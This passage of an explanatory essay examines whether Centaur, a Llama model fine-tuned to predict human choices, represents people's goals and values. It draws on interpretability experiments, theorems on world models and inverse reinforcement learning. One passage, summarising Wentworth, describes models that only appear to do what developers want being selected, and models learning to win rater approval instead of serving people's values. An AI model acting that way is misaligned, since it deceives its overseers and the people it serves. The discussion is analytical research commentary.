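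The first term makes the features keep the information in the activations, and the second pushes most features to zero. (This β is unrelated to the one in the softmax.) The autoencoder is trained without reward or value labels, unlike a probe, which is trained to find one quantity chosen in advance. Researchers then search its features for one that behaves like a prediction error. With many features in each of 80 layers, some will correlate with prediction error by chance, so a match needs further testing.

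To test whether Llama uses a feature, Demircan and colleagues switched it off, rebuilt the activations without it, and let the model continue from there. As a control, they did the same with the feature that correlated least with the prediction error.

The first of the three tasks was a simplified two-step task, in which Llama chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose left or right again for a reward. It played 100 sessions of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds of each. Llama earned more reward than chance, but the 8-billion-parameter version did not. A learner that takes future rewards into account also described Llama's choices better than one that considers only immediate rewards (total negative log-likelihood of 2,729 versus 2,864, where lower is better).

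In the second task, Llama read the moves of a simulated learner finding its way across a grid of 25 squares and predicted the next move. This task is the most similar to Centaur's, which is to predict someone else's choices. Llama's predictions were worse when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones, so it was not just copying patterns in the moves. In the third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 places and predicted the next place.

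| Task | Correlation of the best features with the prediction error | Effect of switching them off |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step | 0.58 | Llama earned less and behaved less like a value learner |
| Grid | at least 0.75 (four features) | Llama predicted the moves less accurately |
| Random walk | 0.60 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

An accuracy of 24.3% is close to the best possible in the random walk, because most places lead at random to one of four others. In the grid task, switching off the control features made very little difference. In the two-step task, switching off the control feature did not make Llama's choices less like those of a value learner. Setting the matching feature to a large negative number also weakened the value signals in later layers.

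In the random walk task, researchers could tell from Llama's activations, starting around layer 20, whether a place was a gateway between two parts of the network of places. Predicting the next place didn't require this information, and its presence in the activations doesn't show that Llama used it.

This is good evidence that Llama's activations contain something like a prediction error and that Llama uses it. The control features are a limitation, because the features that correlate least with the prediction error may do little in the task. A more specific test would raise the prediction-error feature after a loss and check whether Llama repeats the losing choice. Demircan and colleagues add that their autoencoders are specific to each task and that they don't know how Llama computes the signal.

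The findings are also relevant to whether Centaur can learn during a session while its parameters stay fixed. Llama's parameters were fixed too, but its activations contained a learning signal that changed with each outcome. Centaur may have inherited this signal, though fine-tuning could have altered it.

Neuroscientists have found similar prediction errors in the dopamine systems of several species, so Llama and animal brains may share this part of learning. But the experiments included no human data, and sharing one signal doesn't mean Llama learns or chooses as people do in other respects.

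Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer tool that might make it easier to search Centaur for such signals. The tool translates a model's activations directly into text, partly because the output of sparse autoencoders is still hard to interpret. A psychologist could use it to get a rough description of what Centaur encodes before a choice, but would still have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses what the text describes.

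### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can also predict almost perfectly without having learned the law behind its data. Vafa and colleagues showed this with planets, whose motion follows a law that physicists already know. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry, but only Isaac Newton's later theory explained them with a law of force that also applied to other problems:

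F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and r is the distance between them.

The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly.

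Next, they fine-tuned it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in three of the five the force didn't depend on distance. When a comparison model was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

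The transformer may have failed partly because its input contained too little information about mass to calculate the force. The input consisted only of positions, and a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, although the force is proportional to that mass. Missing information about mass doesn't easily explain why distance was absent from three of the formulas, since the positions determine it.

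Vafa and colleagues also used a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. It measures how a model generalizes from a little data rather than what its activations contain. They fine-tuned the model on many small artificial datasets in which the right answer depends only on the underlying state, such as the position of the pieces in Othello. A model that has learned to rely on the board position should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and usually different answers for sequences that lead to different boards.

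For a transformer trained on Othello games, the results were as follows (1 is perfect):

| | Same answer for the same board | Different answers for different boards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello games | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Not trained on games | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Training on games didn't help the transformer treat identical boards alike, and it made it worse at telling different boards apart. Yet about 90% of the moves the trained models rated most likely were legal. When the researchers fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The models seem to have kept only the information about the board needed to predict a legal move.

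Centaur might likewise keep only enough information about a task to predict the next key press, without a general account of how people choose. The evidence from orbits and Othello can't show that it does, because those models were trained only on coordinates or moves. Centaur started from a language model trained on a vast range of text, including explanations of why people do things.

Psychologists could run the same kind of test on Centaur. They could fine-tune it on a few bandit sessions with artificial labels that depend only on the Rescorla–Wagner values of the two machines, then give it new sessions that reach the same values through different choices and payoffs. If Centaur gave the new sessions the same labels, that would suggest it generalizes based on these values. A failure would be harder to interpret than with the planets, because people may not use these values to choose.

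## Whether predicting choices requires representing goals and values

In a Rescorla–Wagner learner, a "value" is an estimate of what a slot machine pays, whereas in everyday speech a person's values are things they think worth protecting, such as honesty or fairness. No study appears to have searched Centaur for a representation of values in the everyday sense, or of the goals people pursue. But there is a general argument that any sufficiently good predictor of human choices must have such a representation.

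### The argument from compactness

The argument has three premises:

1. People act on goals.
2. A goal summarizes behavior compactly, because the same goal explains choices in many situations.
3. Training favors compact summaries that carry over to new cases.

If all three hold, a model that predicts people well enough will represent their goals, because that is the cheapest way to do it.

Choices between money now and money later show how compact such a summary can be. A standard formula for the value people put on a delayed payment is:

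value today = amount / (1 + a × days of delay)

The parameter *a* measures impatience. For someone with *a* = 0.01, $100 in 50 days is worth about $67 today, so they would rather have $70 now. For someone with *a* = 0.002, it is worth about $91, so they would wait for the $100. A model that estimates *a* from a person's first few answers can predict their answers to thousands of other offers.

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth explained why training might favor summaries of this kind. Wentworth first warned that a model can predict well without them. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict everything the person did and would contain their values somewhere, but nobody could point to them. Nor could anyone point to the trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks trained for prediction often represent trees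 in a simple way, for example with a single neuron that responds to them.

Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no predictable difference to anything far away, but the fact that it is a tree does. A simulation that tracks every molecule doesn't need such summaries, but real networks can't track everything, so they have to keep the information that is useful elsewhere and drop the rest. Wentworth thought "human" was a natural abstraction too, and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. In the essay, Wentworth estimated a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will end up with a simple representation of human values.

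Wentworth later separated two claims that this estimate had combined, becoming more confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but less certain that human values themselves are. The distinction matters for Centaur, which could represent points, treasure and pedestrians without representing how much people value each of them.

A participant's impatience still affects their choices on trial 200, when the key they pressed on trial 5 hardly matters. Summarizing that impatience therefore helps a model predict choices later in the same session. Training gives the model much less reason to form a summary that carries over from choices between payments to choices between slot machines, because each transcript in Psych-101 covers only one experiment and doesn't show how the same person behaved in another. A model that learned separate patterns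 for each experiment could fit the training data just as well.

The evidence on whether training favors general summaries is mixed. Oh and Gobet's 0.6-billion-parameter model matched Centaur in familiar experiments, but small models did clearly worse than large ones in new experiments. This would be expected if small models mostly learn how people behave in particular experiments. The transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law also shows that a model can predict very well without learning the most general summary, even a very compact one.

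### What the theorems assume

Formal results seem to offer firmer support. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and so what would happen if someone changed one.

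A simplified example shows how the proof works. A forecaster announces "rain" whenever rain is more likely than not, and we want to know what probability q they give to rain on a normal day. We tell them that a machine will force rain with probability p and otherwise leave the weather alone. The probability of rain is now:

p + (1 − p) × q

We raise p until the forecast switches from "fine" to "rain". If it switches at p = 0.29, then 0.29 + 0.71 × q = 0.5, so q is about 0.3. If we made enough changes like this to every relevant variable, we could work out the forecaster's whole causal model from the forecasts alone.

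Applied to Centaur, the decision is a prediction, and the environment is everything that leads a person to a choice, including the payoffs, their memory and their goals. If goals are among the causes of choices, a robust enough predictor must have learned how they affect choices. But Centaur has to meet the theorem's assumptions first:

| Assumption | Does Centaur meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent's decisions don't affect the environment it is judged on | Yes, when it predicts a real participant's choices |
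| Its decisions stay close to the best possible after any local change to any relevant variable | Nobody has shown this |
| It knows which change has occurred | Only if the transcript mentions the change |

The second assumption is the most demanding. A local change fixes, shifts or flips one variable regardless of the values of the others. For a predictor of people, such changes would include doubling the payoffs, removing the limit on memory, and replacing the goal of winning points with the goal of losing them. The theorem requires good predictions of what people would do after each change. Neither Liu and Ding's misleading order nor Xie's swap of payoffs tests this, because both studies altered the text but kept the choices participants had made under the original conditions.

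Even a predictor that met every assumption of the theorem would have learned only the actual causes of choices. If people in some task choose mainly from habit, the causal model would contain the habit. Concluding that the predictor represents goals therefore still requires the premise that people act on goals. Richens and Everitt also show only that the agent's decisions are informationally equivalent to a causal model, which means that someone could reconstruct the model from them. The network need not have a separate part that encodes a goal.

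A second theorem concerns agents that pursue goals over several steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, showed how to recover the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, using only the agent's choices when given various goals. The error is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of sub-goals the agent can achieve in sequence, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For P = 0.5 and an agent that matches the best possible one (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.10 when n = 51 and 0.05 when n = 201. But if the agent only has to achieve the right outcome on the next step, its choices may reveal nothing about P.

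This theorem gives little reason to expect goals inside Centaur, which was trained to predict the next response, not to steer events toward an outcome. The theorem also takes the agent's goal as given and recovers the environment. Inferring a goal from behavior is the reverse problem, known as inverse reinforcement learning.

The result that most closely fits a passive predictor is in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), which treats prediction as a series of bets between two outcomes. Nayebi assumes only that the agent does well on average, and allows some of the environment to be hidden, as a participant's goals are. Suppose one outcome has a 75% chance and the other 25%, and the agent wins 5% less often than it would by always betting on the more likely one. It then bets on the less likely outcome only 7.5% of the time. If two histories call for opposite bets, an agent this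 good has to tell them apart, so its memory must encode the difference.

Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its tasks never test. For example, two participants might play slot machines in exactly the same way, although one plans to give the winnings to charity and the other plans to keep them. A model can predict both participants' choices perfectly without representing this difference.

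### Goals written into the transcript

In many experiments, a model doesn't have to infer the goal because the instructions state it. In the sample transcripts that Binz and colleagues published, the instructions for one slot-machine task tell participants to choose the machines that will give them the most points. In another experiment, participants have to estimate a hormone level correctly. One version of the two-step task explains that antimatter is bad because each piece destroys a piece of treasure.

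Centaur may not need these statements either. It kept most of its advantage over guessing when Oh and Gobet removed the instructions. It might have inferred the goal from the trials, or it might have learned during fine-tuning that people usually prefer more points. In the second case, the model would treat the goal as fixed, and training would do little to change that if people want more points in nearly every experiment that awards them.

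A better test would vary the goal and collect new choices from people. Both groups would see the same options, but one would be instructed to finish with as many points as possible and the other with as few as possible. People in the second group should choose a certain 1 point over a certain 5. If Centaur predicted this on the first trial, before seeing any of their choices, it would have to be using the stated goal. Success would still show only that it can apply a goal it is given in writing.

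People's goals also explain only part of the data. In a memory experiment, nearly everyone is trying to answer correctly, so that goal can't explain why one person remembers a letter and another forgets it. To predict those differences, a model has to account for the limits of memory.

### What each kind of task could reveal

A choice can show different things about a person's task goals, stable preferences and values. A task goal is the aim set by the instructions, and it usually ends with the session. A stable preference is a lasting tendency to rank some outcomes above others across different situations. A value is something a person considers worth pursuing or protecting, and would give as a reason for a choice. Preferences and values can conflict, as when someone is impatient with money and wishes they weren't.

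In one of the sample transcripts in Psych-101, a participant chooses between an 80% chance of 4 points and a certain 3 points, with the result added to their bonus. The gamble averages 3.2 points, so someone who wanted only the highest average payoff would take it, but the participant chose the certain 3. This could be a slip. If the same person kept choosing the certain option with other amounts and on other days, we could call it a stable preference, but we still wouldn't know whether they needed the money for rent or disapproved of gambling.

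The experiments differ greatly in how much they could reveal beyond the task goal:

| Task | What choices mainly show | In Centaur's training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering letters or digits | Limits of memory | Yes |
| Learning categories | How people learn rules from feedback | Yes |
| Picking the odd one out | Which objects seem similar | Yes |
| Slot machines | How people learn and explore | Yes |
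| Gambles | Attitudes to risk | Yes |
| Payments now or later | Patience | Yes |
| Economic games | Selfishness, fairness and trust | No, only used for testing |
| Moral dilemmas | Whose lives people think should come first | No, only used for testing |

The two kinds of experiment most likely to reveal values are thus the ones Binz and colleagues kept for testing. About 24% of the choices in Psych-101 come from a single odd-one-out experiment, and picking a fox as the odd one out from a fox, a tablet and a vent reveals almost nothing about what a person wants.

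Another 20% come from two tests of risk-taking. In one, participants pump up a balloon for points and lose them if it bursts before they stop. In the other, they turn over cards until they stop or hit a losing one. These tasks can reveal attitudes to risk, but a model's average score is a poor measure of whether it has captured those attitudes. Centaur's NLL in the balloon task is only 0.06, partly because nearly every response is another pump. The most informative response is the decision to stop, which happens at most once per balloon.

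Centaur's improvement over Llama was larger for moral dilemmas than for any of the other five experiments in the same set of tests. Centaur had not trained on these dilemmas, so it can't have learned from them whom people choose to spare. Fine-tuning may have made Llama's existing knowledge of moral opinions easier to use, or it may mainly have taught the model the response format. Good predictions might also come from a few simple rules, such as that people tend to save the larger group. Such rules partly describe what people value on average, but not necessarily what any individual values. The dilemmas are also hypothetical, so participants face no consequences for their answers.

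The social prediction game comes closer to testing whether Centaur can infer motives. The original experiment studied how people use other players' hidden motives, such as greed, to predict those players' choices in four different games. Centaur predicted the human players much better than it predicted the artificial agent. It could have done so by learning which motives people tend to have, or only which moves they tend to make. A stronger test would show Centaur a player's choices in one game and measure how much this improved its predictions for the same player in another.

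Evidence that predicting choices well requires representing a person's stable preferences is weaker still. Questionnaires measure traits that should carry over from one situation to another, but Binz and colleagues found that adding questionnaire results to the transcripts in Psych-201 barely helped language models predict individuals' choices.

### Knowledge from text and knowledge from choices

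If Centaur does represent human goals, it probably got most of that ability from Llama. Novels, news stories and online discussions often explain what people do by what they want. To predict the next word after "She saved every month because she wanted to", a model has to represent something about human goals. Text also describes the same person in many situations, which Psych-101 doesn't do. Wentworth's argument therefore applies much better to pretraining than to fine-tuning.

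Fine-tuning trains Centaur only to predict people's responses, not to infer the reasons for them. Centaur might learn to make more use of the information about goals that it inherits from Llama, or it might learn shortcuts that make this information unnecessary.

The scores in new experiments give a rough idea of how much of the predictive ability was there before fine-tuning. The last column shows how much of Centaur's improvement over guessing Llama had already achieved:

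| Experiment | Guessing | Llama | Centaur | Llama's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.51 | about a third |
| Maggie's farm | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.42 | about 70% |
| Logic questions | about 2.04 | 1.92 | 1.65 | about 30% |

None of this shows how much information about goals either model represents. In Maggie's farm, for instance, Llama could predict choices well by using a participant's tendency to return to a machine that has just given a reward.

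Researchers could separate the two sources by looking for the same representation in Llama and Centaur. They might collect stories and transcripts in which people take the same action for different reasons, and search Llama's activations for a representation that varies with the reason. They could then alter that representation in both models and measure how much the predicted choices change. A larger effect in Centaur would suggest that fine-tuning had made its predictions depend more on goals, while a smaller effect would suggest that fine-tuning had led it to predict choices in other ways.

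### Predicting greed without being greedy

A model can represent people's goals without sharing them. It is trained to predict participants' choices, not to maximize the points or money they win. If a participant takes all the money in an economic game, a model that predicts this gets a low loss, as it would for predicting generosity in a generous participant. In a slot-machine task, it also gets a low loss for correctly predicting that someone will stay with the worse machine.

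The distinction between having a goal and imitating someone who has it is less clear when the predictions are used to choose actions. In an open-loop simulation, Centaur's predictions become the simulated participant's choices, so a simulated greedy person takes the money in the game. If a company let the model control a bank account this way, the customers might not care whether it was greedy or only imitating greed. But the two could behave differently in new circumstances. A system trying to get money would look for new ways to get it, while an accurate imitator would do what the person would have done, including making the same mistakes.

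Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves that an agent's choices encode a model of the world but doesn't show what the agent uses that model for. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model is enough to find good decisions for any objective that depends on the same variables. Accurate knowledge of what people want could therefore help a system to serve them or, equally, to sell them things they will regret buying.

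In the Psych-201 paper, Binz and colleagues use "behavioral alignment" to mean similarity between a model's behavior and people's. They distinguish this from alignment in AI safety, which means compliance with human preferences and values. Training for the second kind can reduce the first. Post-training is meant to make models more helpful, but it made them worse at predicting what people do.

### Human values as a target for later training

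A model that represents human values without acting on them could still be useful, because later training might connect the representation to what the model does. Wentworth describes how this could happen without anyone planning it. Developers first train a model to predict, and it forms a simple representation of human values. They then train it on data about what people want, such as ratings of its answers. The easiest way for the model to get good ratings may be to use the representation it already has, in which case its behavior ends up guided by a fairly accurate representation of human values.

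Ratings are only a proxy for what people want. A rater may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and a model that learns to predict raters precisely will learn that preference too. Wentworth's scenario therefore needs data good enough to point the model toward human values but too noisy for it to learn the raters' quirks. Wentworth warns that there may be no such middle ground, and gives this step a 10–20% chance of working even if the simple representation exists. Wentworth estimates the chance that the whole path works at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

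Centaur seems to have been trained on too much data to fall in this middle ground. From more than ten million choices, a model can learn a lot about how people behave in psychology experiments, including habits unrelated to their values. When a participant in the word-recognition test gets "seaplane" wrong, a good predictor would have predicted the mistake, but an assistant that served the participant's goal would give the right answer. Later training would therefore have to target what the participant was trying to do rather than the key they were likely to press.

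Researchers could first try to find the representation of values and then train a model to act on it. Wentworth considers this route plausible but notes that we don't know what kind of mathematical object to look for and might not recognize it if we saw it. A probe could easily pick up something that usually accompanies a person's values, such as what most people approve of. If developers then rewarded a model for raising the probe's output, it might learn to win approval without doing what people value.

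Wentworth thinks deception is the most likely way for the scenario to fail if developers can try again after mistakes. The system need not intend to deceive anyone. If developers keep whichever models seem to do what they want, they will also keep models that only seem to, and they could not tell from the process which kind they had. Comparing a model's choices with people's would not be enough to distinguish them, because many different goals can produce the same choices.

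## Why many different goals fit the same choices

A choice depends on what a person wants, what they believe, and how they use the two to decide. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day may like the umbrella, may expect rain, or may take it every day out of habit. A model can correctly predict that this person will carry an umbrella without identifying the reason.

The softmax rule makes the problem exact. Suppose each option has a utility, a number for how much the person wants it. The choice probabilities then depend only on the difference in utility multiplied by the person's sensitivity (the inverse temperature β), so very different people can make the same choices:

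| Person | Utility of A minus utility of B | Sensitivity | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A a lot, chooses loosely | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Wants A a little, chooses carefully | 0.5 | 2 | 73% |
| Wants B, tends to pick what they like less | −1 | −1 | 73% |

Repeating this choice any number of times would not distinguish them, and a model that assigned A a probability of 73% would get the same negative log-likelihood on all three.

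*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that rescaling the rewards makes no observable difference if the noise is rescaled to match. This is often harmless, since the loose chooser and the careful one both want A, but it matters when psychologists compare groups. If patients in a slot-machine study have a lower β than other people, they may care less about points or choose less carefully. The person who wants B poses a more serious problem, because someone trying to help might give them A instead.

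### A taste or a mistake

Consider again the participant in Psych-101 who took a certain 3 points over an 80% chance of 4. Here are two explanations:

- Extra points matter less and less to the participant, so that utility is the square root of the points. The gamble is worth 0.8 × √4 = 1.6, and the certain option √3 ≈ 1.73.
- Utility is simply the number of points, but the participant treats 0.8 as if it were 0.7. The gamble is then worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, less than 3.

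The square root describes the taste of a participant who understands the odds and prefers safety. A participant who treats 0.8 as 0.7 may be misjudging the odds, and if so would want the gamble once they understood them. An adviser who respected people's tastes but corrected their mistakes would therefore recommend the safe option to the first participant and the gamble to one who had misjudged the odds.

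Prospect theory allows both explanations, but more choices can help separate them. For a participant who values points by their square root, the gamble is worth as much as a certain 2.56 points (1.6²). For one who treats a probability of 0.8 as 0.7, it is worth 2.8. If offered a certain 2.7 points, the first participant would take them and the second would gamble.

But a different misperception would hide the difference again. Suppose someone treats every probability p as p², so that 0.8 becomes 0.64. For any gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, compared with a certain y:

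p × √x > √y exactly when p² × x > y

The second inequality is the first one squared, so a person with square-root utility and a person who squares the probabilities prefer the same option in every choice of this form.

Gambles with two prizes can distinguish someone with square-root utility from someone who treats a 50% chance of the larger prize as 25%. For a 50% chance of 4 points and a 50% chance of 1, the first person's expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, the same as for a certain 2.25 points. The second person values the gamble at 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 points, so only the first would choose it over a certain 2 points. Even then, the second person's choices would show only that they give the larger prize too little weight. They may believe its chance is 25%, or they may know it is 50% and care more about avoiding disappointment.

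### Rewards that fit any behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized all the reward functions that make a given way of acting optimal, and there are a great many. The simplest gives every outcome a reward of zero, which makes all actions equally good and any behavior optimal. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule gives a definite answer but adds no evidence about what the agent wants.

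Assuming softmax choices instead of optimal ones rules out the zero reward, because a person who cared about nothing would choose at random. It leaves other candidates that are nearly as empty. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work in economics and machine learning, give one that always fits:

reward of an option = ln P(the person chooses it)

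For someone who picks A 73% of the time, the rewards are −0.31 for A and −1.31 for B. They differ by 1, so the softmax with a sensitivity of 1 returns 73%. The same method could turn Centaur's predictions into a reward function that fits people exactly as well as Centaur does. That function would only restate the behavior, so if most participants pressed the wrong key for some word, it would rank the wrong answer above the right one.

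The same choices can also fit a reward for an outcome or a reward for the steps that lead to it. In a simplified version of the two-step task, spaceship V always flies to planet M and spaceship F always flies to planet S. One participant values the treasure on M at 0.4 and the treasure on S at 0.8. Another doesn't care about treasure but enjoys the flights, valuing a flight on V at 0.4 and a flight on F at 0.8. Both get the same total reward from each trip, so with a sensitivity of 1 both choose F 60% of the time.

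Rawat and Rust give the general rule for such swaps:

new reward = old reward + γ × expected h(next situation) − h(current situation)

Here γ is the discount factor and h can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. The choices stay the same because h takes away on leaving a situation what it added on entering. In the spaceship example, γ is 1 and h is 0.4 on M, 0.8 on S and 0 elsewhere. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behavior in a single environment can't narrow the reward function any further than this, even when researchers know the discount factor, how the environment works, and that people follow the softmax.

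### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the case where researchers don't know how people turn their wants into choices. They described a person as a reward function plus a planner, where the planner is everything that leads from the reward function to behavior, including biases and mistakes. They assumed that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so their result would apply even to a successor to Centaur that predicted behavior perfectly.

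Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits any behavior, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that behavior regardless of the reward.

An obvious reply is that scientists should prefer the simplest explanation. The argument from compactness makes a similar assumption about training. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward function and the planner. They found that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

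| What the person wants | How the person decides |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Does what they do, regardless of reward |
| To do exactly what they do | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing exactly what they do | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the person's behavior, so any explanation that fits must contain at least about as much information as the behavior itself. Each of the absurd explanations is a program for the behavior plus a few fixed lines of code, so none can be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits.

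A similar trick reverses any sensible explanation of a person's choices. If the choices fit "wants treasure and plans well", they also fit "hates treasure and plans backwards". The second program needs only two extra minus signs, so preferring the simpler program doesn't settle which of these opposite accounts of what the person wants is right. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an agent acting on an inferred reward function could fall short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

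Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with an informal argument, that the true explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The theorem depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation has the shortest code. What counts as reasonable is an open question.

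This weakens the argument from compactness, because a compact summary of behavior need not separate what people want from the mistakes they make. It doesn't prove that a neural network would learn an absurd explanation, since training doesn't search for the shortest program and Llama learned from text in which people explain themselves.

### Changing the environment

Researchers can narrow the possibilities by watching how choices change. Suppose they swap the spaceships' destinations and tell the participants. The probability of choosing F would be:

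| Participant | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Wants treasure, plans well | 60% | 40% |
| Enjoys the flights | 60% | 60% |
| Hates treasure, plans backwards | 60% | 40% |

Let *f* be how much more a participant enjoys flying on F than on V, and *t* how much more they value the treasure on S than on M. With a sensitivity of 1, the log odds of choosing F are *f* + *t* before the swap and *f* − *t* after it. If the researchers measure 0.4 before the swap, they know only that *f* + *t* = 0.4, which many pairs of values satisfy. If they then measure −0.4 after the swap, *f* must be 0 and *t* must be 0.4.

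Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general version of this in 2021. But the person who hates treasure and plans backwards is still in the running. That person's choices would match those of the treasure lover in every environment, so only an assumption about how people decide can exclude them. The theorem makes such an assumption, as do the other recent results that Rawat and Rust describe:

| What researchers have besides ordinary choices | What they can then work out | Conditions |
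|---|---|---|
| Choices in a second, sufficiently different environment | The reward function, apart from a constant added to every reward | Softmax choices, and the same reward function in both environments |
| The reward of one option in every situation | All the other rewards | Softmax choices, with known beliefs and a known discount factor |
| The whole reward function | The person's beliefs | Limits on the form the beliefs can take |

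The second method has worked for readers of serialized fiction, where researchers assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit every choice with the wrong rewards, and it may then fail in new conditions. For the third method, Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They then used serve directions to infer how the players thought each direction affected their chances of winning.

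Instructions can put psychologists in a similar position. If participants are told to collect points, researchers can treat points as the reward and use their choices to study their beliefs. This works only to the extent that participants adopt that goal, and some may mainly want to finish quickly.

Psych-101 includes some sessions in which the environment changes. In the long games of the horizon task, participants may favor the less familiar machine as a way to earn more points, but in games with one free choice, favoring it suggests that they like the unknown or made a mistake.

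Neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 follows the same person across experiments, and participants in different studies may want different things. Researchers might learn more about stable preferences from a few hundred people who each did ten different tasks than from another hundred thousand who each did one.

### Other kinds of evidence

Response times can provide clues that choices don't. Someone who slows down when two options are close in value is probably comparing them, while someone who always answers at the same speed may be guessing. But the response-time analysis of Centaur can't distinguish the three people in the softmax example, because it used the entropy of the choice probabilities, which is 0.58 for all three.

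Psychologists can also ask people for their reasons. The participant who took the certain 3 points might say "I wanted to be sure of something" or "I thought the gamble would lose about a third of the time". Such answers are direct evidence of whether the choice came from taste or misperception, but they are not conclusive. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed what people said about their values, and a study in which people sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Reasoning written by a language model, such as the one Zhu and colleagues trained, is even weaker evidence because it doesn't come from the participants.

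People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observing behavior, called normative assumptions. One might be that someone who has heard the rules and keeps picking the slot machine that gives more points probably likes points. Llama's training text contains many judgments of this kind, so Centaur may have inherited some of these assumptions. If so, it has an advantage over a model trained only on choices, provided that people's written explanations are mostly right.

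Wrong assumptions about how people choose can mislead a method that infers their goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate, although the hyperbolic formula used for delayed payments describes them better. With *a* = 0.2 in that formula, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because $110 tomorrow is worth only about $92 today. Yet the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth about $15.30 and $14.30 today. A person who discounted at a constant rate would make the same choice both times. A method that assumes a constant rate must therefore dismiss one of the choices as noise or conclude that the person's wants have changed.

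According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the calculation still produces a well-defined reward function if people don't choose as the method assumes, but that function may not be theirs. Nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which wrong models of human choice led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate models reduced those errors. Psychologists' readable models are useful here because they explicitly separate the parts of a choice that come from wants, beliefs and biases, which Centaur's predictions don't do.

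Imperfect assumptions can be good enough for some purposes. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred travelers' preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. The project improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Assuming that people mostly choose sensibly is fairly safe for travelers, because they trade off familiar things such as time, distance and hills, but it is less safe in a psychology experiment designed to bring out biases.

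### A test for goals inside a model

With a trained model, researchers have an option they lack with people, which is to change an internal variable and see what happens. They could use probes and interventions to look for a goal in Centaur in this way:

1. Find a candidate variable in one kind of task.
2. Write down how changing it should affect predictions in unrelated tasks, if it represents what they think it does.
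3. Change it in those tasks, without searching for a new variable in each one.
4. Compare the results with the written predictions, and with the effect of changing an unrelated variable by the same amount.

Take the participant who refused the gamble. Suppose researchers find a variable that makes Centaur predict the gamble when they turn it down. It might represent how sharply the participant's utility curve bends, or how much they underestimate the odds. Other tasks would give different results in the two cases:

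| Task | If the variable is the bend in the utility curve | If it is the misjudged odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 points, or a certain 3 | Shift toward the gamble | Shift toward the gamble |
| $60 now, or $100 in 50 days | Shift toward waiting | No change |
| Guess how often an 80% gamble will win in 100 plays | No change | Guess moves closer to 80 |

The middle row follows from the discounting formula with *a* = 0.01, which divides the value of the later payment by 1.5. With square-root utility, $60 now is worth √60 ≈ 7.7 and the later $100 is worth 10 / 1.5 ≈ 6.7, so the person takes the $60. With plain utility, the values are 60 and about 67, so the person waits for the $100. The odds don't affect this choice because both payments are certain.

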